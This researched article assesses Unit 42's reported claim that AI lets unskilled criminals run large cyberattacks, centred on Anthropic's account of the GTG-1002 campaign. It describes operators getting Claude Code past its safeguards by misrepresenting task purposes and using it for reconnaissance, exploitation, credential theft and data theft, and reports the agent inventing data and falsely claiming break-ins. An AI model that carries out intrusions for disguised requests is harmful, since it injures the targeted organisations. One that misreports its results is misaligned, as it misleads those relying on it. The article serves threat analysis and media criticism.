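# Unit 42's January 2026 claim that AI removes the skill barrier to large-scale cyberattacks

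## What did Unit 42 claim in January 2026?

Unit 42 is the threat intelligence and incident response arm of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company. It researches who attacks computer networks and how, and it investigates and contains break-ins. In January 2026 Unit 42 reportedly said that AI lets criminals without special skills carry out large cyberattacks, and that attacks driven entirely by AI begin a new era of automation. It based the statement on an attack on about 30 organizations.

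Neither the January text nor any press report of it from that month has been found, so its exact date, authors, form and wording are unknown. But the company published on the same subject a few weeks before and after, and from those texts we can work out fairly well where the claim came from and how far it went beyond what the company's own specialists were writing.

### What Unit 42 sells and what it can see

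Unit 42's researchers track attackers, and organizations hire its consultants to test their defenses or help after a break-in. Unit 42 says its research also goes into "protections offered by our products and services". The commercial link has become closer since January. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described how an attacker had used AI agents to breach a company's network within hours, and Palo Alto Networks listed a product named Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense beside the article. The company earns more when its customers believe that attacks have changed in kind. That doesn't make the January claim false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the company's case files than to its characterizations of the threat.

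Unit 42 handled more than 500 cases in 2024, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Informe sobre respuesta a incidentes (2025)*, the Spanish edition of its yearly incident report. CSO Online's *Cyber attacks enabled by basic failings, Palo Alto analysis finds* (2026) reports that the next edition drew on 750 incidents in 50 countries. Unit 42 also advertises intelligence from more than 70,000 Palo Alto Networks customers.

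The cases include only organizations that noticed a break-in and could pay for help. More important here, investigators usually work from the victim's end. They can see which commands ran, which accounts the intruder used and what data left the network, but they can rarely see how experienced the intruder was or whether a person or a program chose each step. An AI developer whose model the attacker used has roughly the opposite view, since it has the instructions the attacker typed.

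Unit 42 occasionally sees an attack from the attacker's side. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes a case that became public in August 2026, seven months after the January claim. An attacker's AI agent accidentally started a file server in its own home directory, which let Unit 42's researchers read the configuration files and the instructions to the language models.

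### Intrusions, agents and orchestration

An intrusion usually has five stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which machines, services and people an organization exposes to outsiders. The attacker then gains initial access, often through a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw. The next stage is credential theft, in which the attacker collects passwords, keys and login tokens from whatever they have reached. They use these to try lateral movement, spreading to other machines until they reach something valuable. During exfiltration, they copy data out of the network, and extortion may follow.

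In Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, weaknesses in identity systems, which control who can log in as whom, played a material part in almost 90% of Unit 42's investigations. Attackers increasingly gain access just by logging in. A long intrusion often takes judgment and patience, because the attacker has to read the result of each step, work out what it means and choose the next. AI agents are directly relevant to that work.

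A language model on its own produces only text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that plans and carries out a series of steps toward a goal. A person sets the goal, and the model proposes an action. The surrounding software runs the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes another action. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or someone stops it. Agents can also keep written notes so that a later session can continue the work of an earlier one.

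Orchestration means deciding which step of an attack comes next and directing the tools that carry it out. Attackers have long automated individual steps with scripts, but a script follows a fixed path and tends to fail when the target differs from what its writer expected. *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (Nichols and Heartfield, 2025), a Palo Alto Networks blog post dated 5 December 2025, uses this limitation to distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. It says that scripts and decision trees speed up work in a specific context but do not necessarily carry over from one phase to another.

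People in this debate also distinguish between a human in the loop, who must act at every step, and a human on the loop, who supervises and steps in at a few points.

### Whose attack was it?

Unit 42 almost certainly did not discover the attack on about 30 organizations itself. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations that September. Nichols and Heartfield devoted their December post to that report and cited no comparable case from Unit 42's own files. Nichols discussed the attack again in Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* (2026), dated 7 February. The company therefore discussed Anthropic's case both before and after the January statement, and the number of victims in that statement matches Anthropic's figure.

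Unit 42's own research from those weeks describes no other attack that matches the claim. In early February 2026, Palo Alto Networks listed eight Unit 42 posts dated 20 January to 6 February, and none concerns an AI-run attack on 30 organizations. The largest campaign listed is an espionage operation that compromised governments and critical infrastructure in 37 countries, and the summary describes no role for AI. The one post about attackers' use of language models, from 22 January, concerns web pages that use a model to write malicious code inside the visitor's browser. Its lead researcher, Shehroze Farooqi, told Mayne (2026), in *Unit 42 Threat Bulletin*, that his team had built a proof of concept. The list does not cover the first 19 days of January, so the claim may still refer to an attack that Unit 42 found itself. However, it would be odd for the company to have found a second case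 of the same size and then discuss Anthropic's again in February without mentioning its own.

If Unit 42's January statement was commentary, it added an opinion but no new observations. Any agreement between Unit 42 and Anthropic about GTG-1002 would then rest on the same evidence.

The two readers worded it slightly differently, and the company's own wording also changed. In December, Nichols and Heartfield wrote that the campaign marked a shift from needing a human in the loop to having a supervisor on the loop. The supervisor checked that each phase was sufficiently complete before the next one began. They called this "a thin layer of supervisory human control" and expected the need for it to fade. By February, Nichols was writing that an autonomous agent "doesn't need a human controller because it simply thinks". The January phrase, given in summary as "fully AI-driven", is closer to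 the February wording than to the December wording.

Nichols said that attacking AI agents understand business processes. Three days later, in the bulletin that Mayne edited, Unit 42's Michael Spisak was more reserved, saying that AI "does not understand intent, business logic, or risk". Spisak was talking about AI that writes software for ordinary companies, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but attackers and programmers use much the same models.

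The more revealing difference is about skill. The December and February texts cover speed, stealth and autonomy, and the defenses the company thinks these require. The company doesn't argue in either that an untrained person could have run the GTG-1002 campaign. That half of the January claim must have come from somewhere else, and the company had been making a milder version of it for some time.

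### What the company had said before

In December 2024 Dula Hernández, a systems engineering manager at Palo Alto Networks in Mexico, wrote in the Latin American trade outlet The Standard CIO that AI had lowered the barrier to entry for cybercriminals and let them work with unprecedented efficiency. Hernández also used the phrase "new era" twice, once for the attacks and once for Precision AI, the company's product for defending against them. The main example was a Unit 42 case in which criminals took 2.5 terabytes of data in 14 hours, but Hernández did not show that they had used AI.

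The forecast became more definite in 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* defined agentic AI as systems that make decisions, learn from the outcomes and improve without human intervention, and predicted "a surge in automated, self-directed cyberattacks" as such systems became easier to obtain. Unit 42 had built the framework itself to study how such attacks might run.

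The January claim was less new than its language suggests. Claims about lower barriers and a new era had appeared by 2024, and Nichols and Heartfield had already treated autonomous attacks as a present fact in December 2025. The new part was the stronger claim that criminals need no special skills, which leaves hardly any barrier, whereas a lowered barrier still keeps some would-be attackers out. Unit 42 also tied this claim to a real attack, so a case about autonomy served as evidence about skill.

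In August 2026 Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president for threat intelligence, made a similar claim to Cybersecurity Dive, saying that a lone attacker with the most capable AI could reach the level of a state or a criminal organization without extensive training or experience. This version is a little more careful, since "extensive" leaves room for some training. It also concerns the kind of model that Palo Alto Networks had been testing in early-access programs at Anthropic and OpenAI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes a similar conclusion to Anthropic in September 2026, that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers held over lone criminals.

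### Four claims in one

The January statement bundles together four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Criminals no longer need special skills.
2. An attack can run entirely on AI.
3. This works at large scale.
4. A new era has begun.

A fully automated attack by a state intelligence service would be little evidence of what amateurs can do. If an amateur used AI to attack a single small firm successfully, that would not show whether amateurs can carry out large-scale attacks.

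The skill barrier includes the knowledge, experience and labor of several people that a large attack has traditionally needed. The best support for the claim would be a case in which investigators identify the attacker, establish that the person had little training, and show that the intrusion would otherwise have needed an expert. Controlled trials would also help. Researchers would give novices the same task with and without AI and measure the difference in their results, which is called uplift. It would count against the claim if novices with AI still got stuck at the difficult stages, or if the attackers in the best-known cases turned out to be experienced. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for the claim because Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

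Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* describes one case of a plainly unskilled attacker, which Unit 42 published on 17 February 2026. The extortionist, visibly drunk and in bed, recorded a threat video while reading an AI-written script word for word from a screen. The model had supplied a professional extortion strategy with deadlines and pressure tactics. This helped with one part of the crime, but the threat had little technical substance, and the case doesn't show that the model could have given the attacker the ability to break into a network.

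Showing that an attack ran entirely on AI requires a record of who made each decision. Logs that showed no human input between a single initial instruction and the theft of data would be conclusive. Evidence that people chose the methods, corrected the agent's mistakes or approved each phase would count against the claim. In December, Nichols and Heartfield urged defenders to match an attacker who uses agents for 90% of an attack. By that description, GTG-1002 falls just short of being fully AI-driven. The claim is easier to defend if "fully AI-driven" means that AI does the hands-on work while a person supervises. But that reading weakens the claim about skills, because a supervisor who must judge whether a phase is complete has to know what a complete one looks like.

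Scale is easy to overstate, because the number of targets is usually the first figure to become public and each attempt takes an AI agent little effort. In the campaign that IT Brew described, the attacker tried to exploit more than 400 targets, but that figure alone doesn't show how many were compromised. A large number of successful intrusions per person involved, ideally against organizations with reasonable defenses, would support the claim. A high failure rate would weaken it, as would evidence that conventional teams can attack as broadly. The espionage campaign in 37 countries suggests that some of them can.

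The claim of a new era is the hardest of the four to test, and no single attack can establish it. Many investigators' caseloads would have to show a lasting change in who attacks, how often, how fast or by what methods, and earlier trends must not already explain that change. If attackers mostly keep doing what they did before, only somewhat faster, "era" is the wrong word. Unit 42's staff have expressed both views. In a mid-2026 opinion piece, Unit 42 contributors, including an intern, found that recent attacks were largely consistent with historical patterns and that AI "is not significantly redefining methods of compromise". In late August, Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at the company, spoke of "a generational shift in cybersecurity", according to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*.

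Rubin drew on the company's tests of frontier models and on real attacks it had since seen. Much of this evidence was not available in January. Even Nichols, in the February essay, left open whether the threat would mature "in six months or six years". The claim could therefore have been premature when Unit 42 made it and still turn out to be true by the end of the year.

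## What happened in the attack on about 30 organizations?

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, and the company began investigating the accounts involved. It published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group behind the activity, GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

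The investigators confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four, and said the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. "About 30" is the number of targets, most of which the attackers failed to breach, but the opening of CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says the group breached at least 30 organizations. Anthropic named no victims. It told the Journal that the attackers had not broken into any part of the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

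Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress on 17 December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The bans stopped the attackers from using Claude but didn't remove them from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the operators had handed lasting access to other teams, and it did not report whether the victims managed to shut the intruders out.

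Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with high confidence. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators kept office hours, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. A careful group can fake its working hours, so the infrastructure is stronger evidence, but Anthropic has kept most of that evidence private. A Chinese embassy spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of smearing China. China's foreign ministry complained that Anthropic had offered no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

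### Who did what at each stage

Klein described how attackers' use of AI changed over 2025. In March, they were copying text to and from a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. In the September campaign, the agent ran the tools itself.

To make that possible, the group had built software, which Anthropic calls a framework, that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results. It connected Claude to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. The operators got Claude to carry out the tasks by misrepresenting their purpose.

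People did nearly all the work at the start. They chose an organization and entered it into the framework, which then had Claude work on several targets at once.

During reconnaissance, Claude examined each target's exposed systems, catalogued the services running on them and looked for possible weaknesses. It kept a separate record for each target. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems. The operators then reviewed the results, and Klein said that Claude did not test the weaknesses until they had done so.

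To gain initial access, Claude researched a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code would work. It then wrote a report for the operator, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked on this stage for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Once inside, Claude again got an operator's approval, then collected passwords, keys and certificates. It tested them on other systems to find out which systems each one opened, so it could also spread through the network. People reviewed the stolen credentials and decided whether to use them on particularly sensitive systems.

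Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously when stealing data. At one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value. In an example of this stage, it also created a hidden account so the attackers could return. Claude worked for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing its findings and approving what to take. A later Anthropic analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), describes a slightly larger role for people. It reports that the agent gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the final download.

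Claude also kept notes throughout on the systems it found, the credentials it collected and the methods it used. The notes let the operators resume an attack days later, or pass it to a colleague, without reconstructing what had happened.

### What does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, which is the best-known number from the case. In its full report, Anthropic applied this range to "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of the intrusions, and put people's share of total effort at 10 to 20%. In a shorter summary with the same title, dated 13 November 2025, it applied the range to "the campaign". Graham told Congress that the range was a share of the work that had previously required humans. In December, Nichols and Heartfield applied the top of the range, 90%, to the whole attack lifecycle.

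The narrowest reading of Anthropic's percentage has the best support, because Anthropic estimated it from the pace, volume and pattern of activity and could see only how the group used Claude. Klein said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole operation. The percentage doesn't seem to include that work, which took place before the attacks, or anything the other teams did after they took over access to a victim's network.

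The attack's speed alone also doesn't show that the AI was choosing the steps. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) Nobody can type commands that fast, but an ordinary script can send them that quickly. The amount of data going into Claude is more informative. It far exceeded the text coming out, which suggests that Claude was analyzing stolen material and not writing explanations for a person to read.

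The percentage of effort is also weak evidence of who was in control. The summary estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". People decided when to go from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to spread further, and which data to take and keep. If "campaign" here means the attack on a single organization, 30 complete attacks would have required 120 to 180 such decisions. The real number was probably much lower, because most attempts failed. In the two worked examples, the operator's share of the time was between 1% and 14%, but nothing irreversible was supposed to happen without the operator's consent.

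Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she said that linking complex phases without human checks remains difficult, and she called the operation "a hybrid model". Her description resembles Anthropic's, which also said that people checked the results between phases. Klein told CyberScoop that these checks were why the company had not called the attack fully automatic.

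It is also unclear who orchestrated the attack. Nichols and Heartfield credited the agent with orchestrating and executing the campaign, and called Claude Code its "primary orchestration framework". The full Anthropic report partly supports them, because in one passage Claude breaks the attack into tasks. In the next paragraph, though, Claude carries out technical actions while the surrounding software tracks the attack and moves it from phase to phase. This matters for the skill barrier because, if the group's own software determined the sequence, much of the planning knowledge came from the people who wrote it. Anthropic hasn't published enough about that software to settle whether it did.

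### What did Claude's mistakes cost the attackers?

Claude frequently overstated its findings in its reports to its operators and sometimes invented data. Some of the credentials it listed did not work, and some of the discoveries it reported as important were public information. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude also reported entering internal systems when it had not.

The operators had to validate every result from the AI before relying on it, which used up some of the time the AI had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it didn't publish an error rate, so we can't tell how much the checking slowed the campaign. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that the false results might explain why the attackers succeeded against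 so few of their targets.

The mistakes also mean that an operator has to know enough to notice them. Klein gave the Journal examples of what the operators typed at the decision points, including "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" A beginner might have missed the problem and approved the next step, or spent days trying to use a password that never existed.

### Doubts in November 2025, and the replies

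Security researchers began to question the report within a day of its publication. They most often complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check it. Investigators who describe a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or signs of particular tools, which other organizations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, so, as Murray pointed out, defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said the report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence.

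Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that these partners included other leading AI developers. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic left defenders with nothing, at least for those with an agreement, but it does not help outsiders judge whether the account is accurate.

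Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the output had been. Anthropic has since answered part of this. Graham described under oath how the work was divided, and Guru and colleagues listed the techniques the group used and said more about what happened inside a victim's network. But the company still hasn't published a failure rate or the operators' instructions, and all the added detail comes from Anthropic.

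Anthropic's is the only first-hand account of the campaign in the public record, and some sources that appear to confirm it depend on it. Nichols and Heartfield noted that the AI Incident Database was "independently" tracking the case, but that database collects press reports, including the Journal article, which relies on Anthropic for its account of the campaign. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the widely used MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, describes the attackers as having a "likely China nexus" and cites Anthropic's report for each technique.

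The low success rate was another reason for doubt. If four of about 30 attempts succeeded, the rate would be roughly 13%. Graham told Congress that the story was not about what this attack had accomplished, and that it was "one data point on a trendline". That is a fair point about the future, but it doesn't change how many of these intrusions failed. It's also hard to say whether 13% is poor, because large technology companies and government agencies are difficult targets and Anthropic gave no success rate for human teams attacking similar ones. For the January claim, the safest reading is that the group attempted attacks on a large scale but succeeded against only a few targets.

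Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic also reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on commodity tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and put its custom work into connecting them. Graham confirmed that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

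Nichols and Heartfield replied that the tools were familiar but their autonomous orchestration across several phases was a real technical advance. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, similarly told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary", but that the largely self-driven orchestration was scary. Guru and colleagues later found some support for this in data on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk, and several low-risk accounts used more. Yet it received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to how the group linked techniques. The score is Anthropic's own, though, and gives extra points for using agentic tools, so it largely reflects the company's existing judgment.

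Beaumont and Wilkes can both be right. An organization with good conventional detection may be able to spot familiar tools whether a person or an AI is running them. But an attacker with few staff who can run those tools against 30 organizations will find more that lack good detection. No one has proven how much of that reach came from the model and how much the group could have had from well-written scripts.

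The last doubt was about motive, with TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reporting that some researchers saw the disclosure as marketing that inflated what AI can do. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it sells Claude and its report advises security teams to try using AI for defense. Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defenders, which may be true but doesn't answer the suspicion. The report is a better reply, because it includes much that a marketing department would have left out. Anthropic disclosed that attackers had got around Claude's safeguards and used it to break into several organizations, and that Claude had repeatedly given them false information.

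Anthropic also had a policy interest. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to choose a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one. She guessed that the hackers wanted to be seen. Graham instead told Congress that they needed Claude because it was among the best models available and US restrictions on chip exports had held back China's own models. He used the case to argue for keeping those restrictions. Neither offered direct evidence of why the group chose Claude.

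### Labor and expertise

Even taken at face value, Anthropic's account supports only part of the January claim. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. AI greatly reduced the labor this group needed, and labor is part of the skill barrier.

The group supplied the expertise itself. Its members built the framework, ran many accounts through a concealed network and could tell a usable result from an invented one. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham suitably limited his conclusion to current models being able to uplift "dedicated, sophisticated groups". Even if Anthropic is wrong to attribute the attack to China, or the attackers were not working for a state, their preparations still suggest that they were experienced.

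The idea that others could do the same may well come from Anthropic too. Anthropic wrote in its report that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now "potentially" carry out similar large-scale attacks. The January statement, as reported, makes the same point without the "potentially". Nothing Anthropic disclosed about GTG-1002 tests this prediction.

The prediction is plausible. Anyone can download the commodity tools, and a framework is software, so its makers could sell it or lose control of it. Klein described an operator who enters a target and clicks a button, which suggests that running such a system takes less skill than building one. But Anthropic did not report that the framework had spread beyond the group, or that anyone without training had operated it.

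Guru and colleagues later argued more broadly that technical skill matters less than it did. Across the 832 banned accounts, the correlation between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, Claude graded that sophistication from the attackers' prompts and tool use, and the score measures risk, not completed break-ins. In Guru and colleagues' analysis, GTG-1002 stood out for the system it had built around the model, which Klein had also called the hardest part to make.

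## How did the press report the claim, in Latin America and elsewhere?

Searches in Spanish, Portuguese and English, some aimed at Mexico and Colombia, found no press report of Unit 42's January claim. The searches did not cover the national press of Argentina, Chile, Peru or Central America, so a report may exist there. The February bulletin that Mayne edited for Unit 42 is about other topics, so it provides no evidence of coverage.

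The gap matters because only summaries of the claim are available. Unit 42 may have said that criminals need no special skills, or it may have said that AI lowers the barrier and a reporter, translator or headline writer made this stronger. Coverage of closely related announcements can't settle which happened, but it shows how easily such wording becomes stronger, and that the company sometimes strengthens it too.

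### January's accounts of the same attack

The closest match in print that month comes from Technology Magazine (2026), a trade title whose January issue discussed the GTG-1002 campaign. It said that AI agents can "drastically lower barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks" and that less experienced attackers "might soon" do what only states had done before. This matches the January claim and keeps its hedge, with "might soon" working much like Anthropic's "potentially". The magazine also mentioned Claude's errors. It was less careful in large type, where it stated that AI "independently" carried out 80 to 90% of the attack, without noting that Anthropic applied that figure only to hands-on work.

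The phrase "new era" was also in circulation. On 22 January the blogger jzmurdock (2026), in *Welcome to a New Era of Cyber Conflict*, wrote that AI had carried out a cyberattack autonomously. The next paragraph named Anthropic's Claude Code and a Chinese state-linked group, and explained that people had set the strategic goals. This is a personal blog and no evidence of what newspapers printed, but it gave a fuller account of the human role than Nichols did two weeks later in the essay for Palo Alto Networks. So the "fully AI-driven" half of the January claim doesn't need a careless reporter to explain it. (The essay also has the AI following a script, which is hard to square with the distinction between scripts and autonomous agents that Nichols and Heartfield had drawn in December.)

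VentureBeat's account of GTG-1002, a single sentence in an article on a later breach of Mexican government agencies, was short but reasonably accurate. It credited Anthropic with the disclosure, called the attackers suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers and applied the 80 to 90% to "tactical operations" against 30 "targets". It left out the approvals, but it would not lead readers to think that 30 organizations had lost data or that the attackers were ordinary criminals.

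### Speed figures on their way into headlines

On 17 February, Unit 42 released its yearly incident report, which the press covered widely. Palo Alto Networks' press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), said attackers were using AI throughout the attack lifecycle, "accelerating attack speeds by 4x over the past year". That figure describes only the fastest cases. CSO Online explained that attackers in those cases went from initial access to exfiltration in 72 minutes, down from nearly five hours.

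CSO Online kept the words "in the fastest attacks" and used its headline to blame basic failings. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* used the same figure to support its headline, though the figure doesn't measure malware. TechRadar also wrote that stealing data had taken around five hours in "the pre-AI era", but the comparison was with the year before, when attackers already had chatbots and Palo Alto Networks' staff were saying that AI lowered the barrier to entry.

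An Indonesian article, VOI's *Palo Alto Networks*, also misreported the 72-minute figure, describing it as an increase in speed "by only 72 minutes". In April, Manila Bulletin's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 warns cyberattacks now move at machine speed* (2026) first correctly gave the figure as the least time an attack can take, but then reported that this speed was "no longer an outlier but a growing norm". The second statement came from an interview with Philippa Cogswell, a managing partner at Unit 42, so the newspaper may have just repeated what she said, but the fastest cases in a sample can't show what is normal. Milburn (2026), in *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*, was more restrained, writing that attackers use AI to enhance their tactics and noting the rise in exfiltration speed as one finding among others.

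Coverage of the drunk extortionist similarly generalized about skill. Infosecurity Magazine put "Low-Skilled Cybercriminals" in its headline and opened with unsophisticated actors who had "started delegating key steps" of extortion to AI, but the finding it described concerned one low-skilled actor. If the January claim began as a remark about one case or one forecast, a reporter could have generalized it to criminals as a whole in the same way.

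The largest number in the coverage came in November 2026, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*. The 1,600% comes from Unit 42's finding that an AI-driven attack can produce an input every 1.4 seconds, against 23.9 seconds for a person, which makes the AI about 17 times as fast. Faisal (2026) explained in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that the 23.9 seconds was the median gap between commands while a human was in control. The headline therefore compares the pace of commands, not the speed of whole attacks. In one campaign Faisal described, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days, or roughly one every ten active seconds. Another campaign lasted 12 days. The headline The Jerusalem Post prepared for social media was better, because it said that AI attacks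 "can be" 1600% faster.

### Similar warnings in Latin America

Six articles published in Latin America, or written for readers there, carry warnings that resemble the January claim. They span about a year and come from different kinds of outlet, but six articles are far too few to characterize the region's press. The table compares three of them by who gave the warning, which AI was involved, who the attackers were, what work people still did, whether an outside expert assessed the warning, and how closely the article follows a company's own text.

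| Article | Warning and AI | Attackers | Human role | Outside expert | Company text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVR, Chile, November 2025 | Google; names its Gemini model | State-backed groups and criminals | People trick the model into helping | None on Google's findings | Summarizes Google's report and keeps a main caveat |
| Radar Tecnológico's *New autonomous AI cyberattacks challenge global security*, for Colombia, undated | Unit 42; no real attack or model | "Cybercriminals" | People program agents that then need no direct supervision | None | Ends with Palo Alto Networks' recommendations |
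| The Standard CIO (2026), regional, 29 May | Check Point; two AI systems, unnamed | Criminals; one operator in the main case | One person directs both systems | None | Summarizes Check Point's report |

Radar Tecnológico's report on Unit 42's 2025 attack framework is the clearest example of a possibility being reported as something already happening. In the original post, Palo Alto Networks described how AI agents "can be leveraged by attackers" to make attacks 100 times faster. Radar Tecnológico wrote that the research reveals how cybercriminals "are beginning to leverage" them, and its headline announced new autonomous attacks that already challenge global security. It also omitted that the attackers in the study were Unit 42's own researchers.

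The article added a count of 411 cyberattacks on Latin American companies and institutions in 2024, which includes espionage and ransomware and has no stated connection to AI agents. It then recommended a unified security platform of the kind Palo Alto Networks sells and praised "platformization", the word Nichols and Heartfield used for the company's own strategy. Although the article is about an experiment, its final sentence refers to "this new era of agentic AI-driven attacks", which is very close to the wording of the January claim. Either the outlet or the company's regional press office could have made these changes, and the article doesn't show which did.

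TVR was more careful with Google's warning. It called the AI an autonomous brain, but it included Google's caveat that this use of AI was still at an early stage, and it named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as sponsors of some of the groups. Its example of the lower barrier was Xanthorox, a $200 tool advertised to novice criminals. The security firm Zynap tracked down the tool's maker, a 23-year-old student who kept the servers at home. TVR rightly presented the tool's abilities as the seller's boasts. However, the article calls Zynap a Spanish firm and mentions a recent arrest by Spain's Guardia Civil, so the text probably came from Spain and is weak evidence of how the Chilean press reported the claim.

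Check Point, another security vendor, came closest to the January claim in substance. According to The Standard CIO, its report found that AI had given one person the operating capacity of a whole criminal team, an argument about labor, with the breach of nine Mexican government agencies as the main example. The article describes criminals with relatively limited resources and a drastically lower barrier to entry, but doesn't establish what the operator knew beforehand. It also doesn't name the two AI systems, so readers can't tell which companies might hold a record of the attacker's instructions. VentureBeat named them as Claude and ChatGPT, credited the security company Gambit with finding the breach, and wrote of "attackers" in the plural, which is at odds with a claim about what one person can do.

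The September article, Inversor Latam's *Palo Alto Networks lanza un servicio de IA defensiva para neutralizar ciberataques* (2026), is a product announcement for Unit 42 Continuous Frontier AI Defense, a service that uses restricted AI models to look for weaknesses in a customer's systems. Just before the sales pitch, the article says that cybercriminals use AI to shorten intrusions by almost 97% in some cases, from weeks to hours. That cut would reduce two weeks to about ten hours, so the arithmetic is plausible. But the article doesn't identify the cases at that point, and "some cases" could mean very few.

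The other two articles show more distance from the vendors, at least in their framing. In Colombia, Semana's *La inteligencia artificial estaría cambiando los ciberataques* (2026) used the conditional "estaría", which Spanish-language journalists use for things they report without confirming. The headline also called the threat unprecedented, though in quotation marks. In November, Metro Puerto Rico's *FBI alerta sobre nueva amenaza de ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* (2026) relayed an FBI warning that criminals were using an automated platform against financial, government and technology organizations around the world. The FBI doesn't sell security products, which removes one reason to doubt the warning. Calling the platform's users "delincuentes" doesn't establish whether they were skilled.

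Outside criticism reached Spanish-language readers at least once. In February, *Google advierte de que los atacantes están integrando la IA directamente* (Riley, 2026) reported that Google saw most of the AI use it had observed as a complement to human operators. The article also quoted Ilia Kolochenko, who was unimpressed by Google's report. Kolochenko is independent of Google but works in the same industry, as head of the security company ImmuniWeb, and the Spanish version of the article appears on ImmuniWeb's website.

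### Company texts under other names

Reliance on company material is also common outside Latin America. *Unit 42 by Palo Alto Networks Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework*, bylined Tawfik, opens with the company's May 2025 post word for word, including its "we", so Tawfik appears to be describing "alarming shifts we have seen". CXO Insight Middle East ran an article under almost the same headline, *Unit 42 by Palo Alto Networks develops Agentic AI attack framework*, in August 2025, three months after the company's post. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* likewise presented the February report as a press release, a day after the company issued its own.

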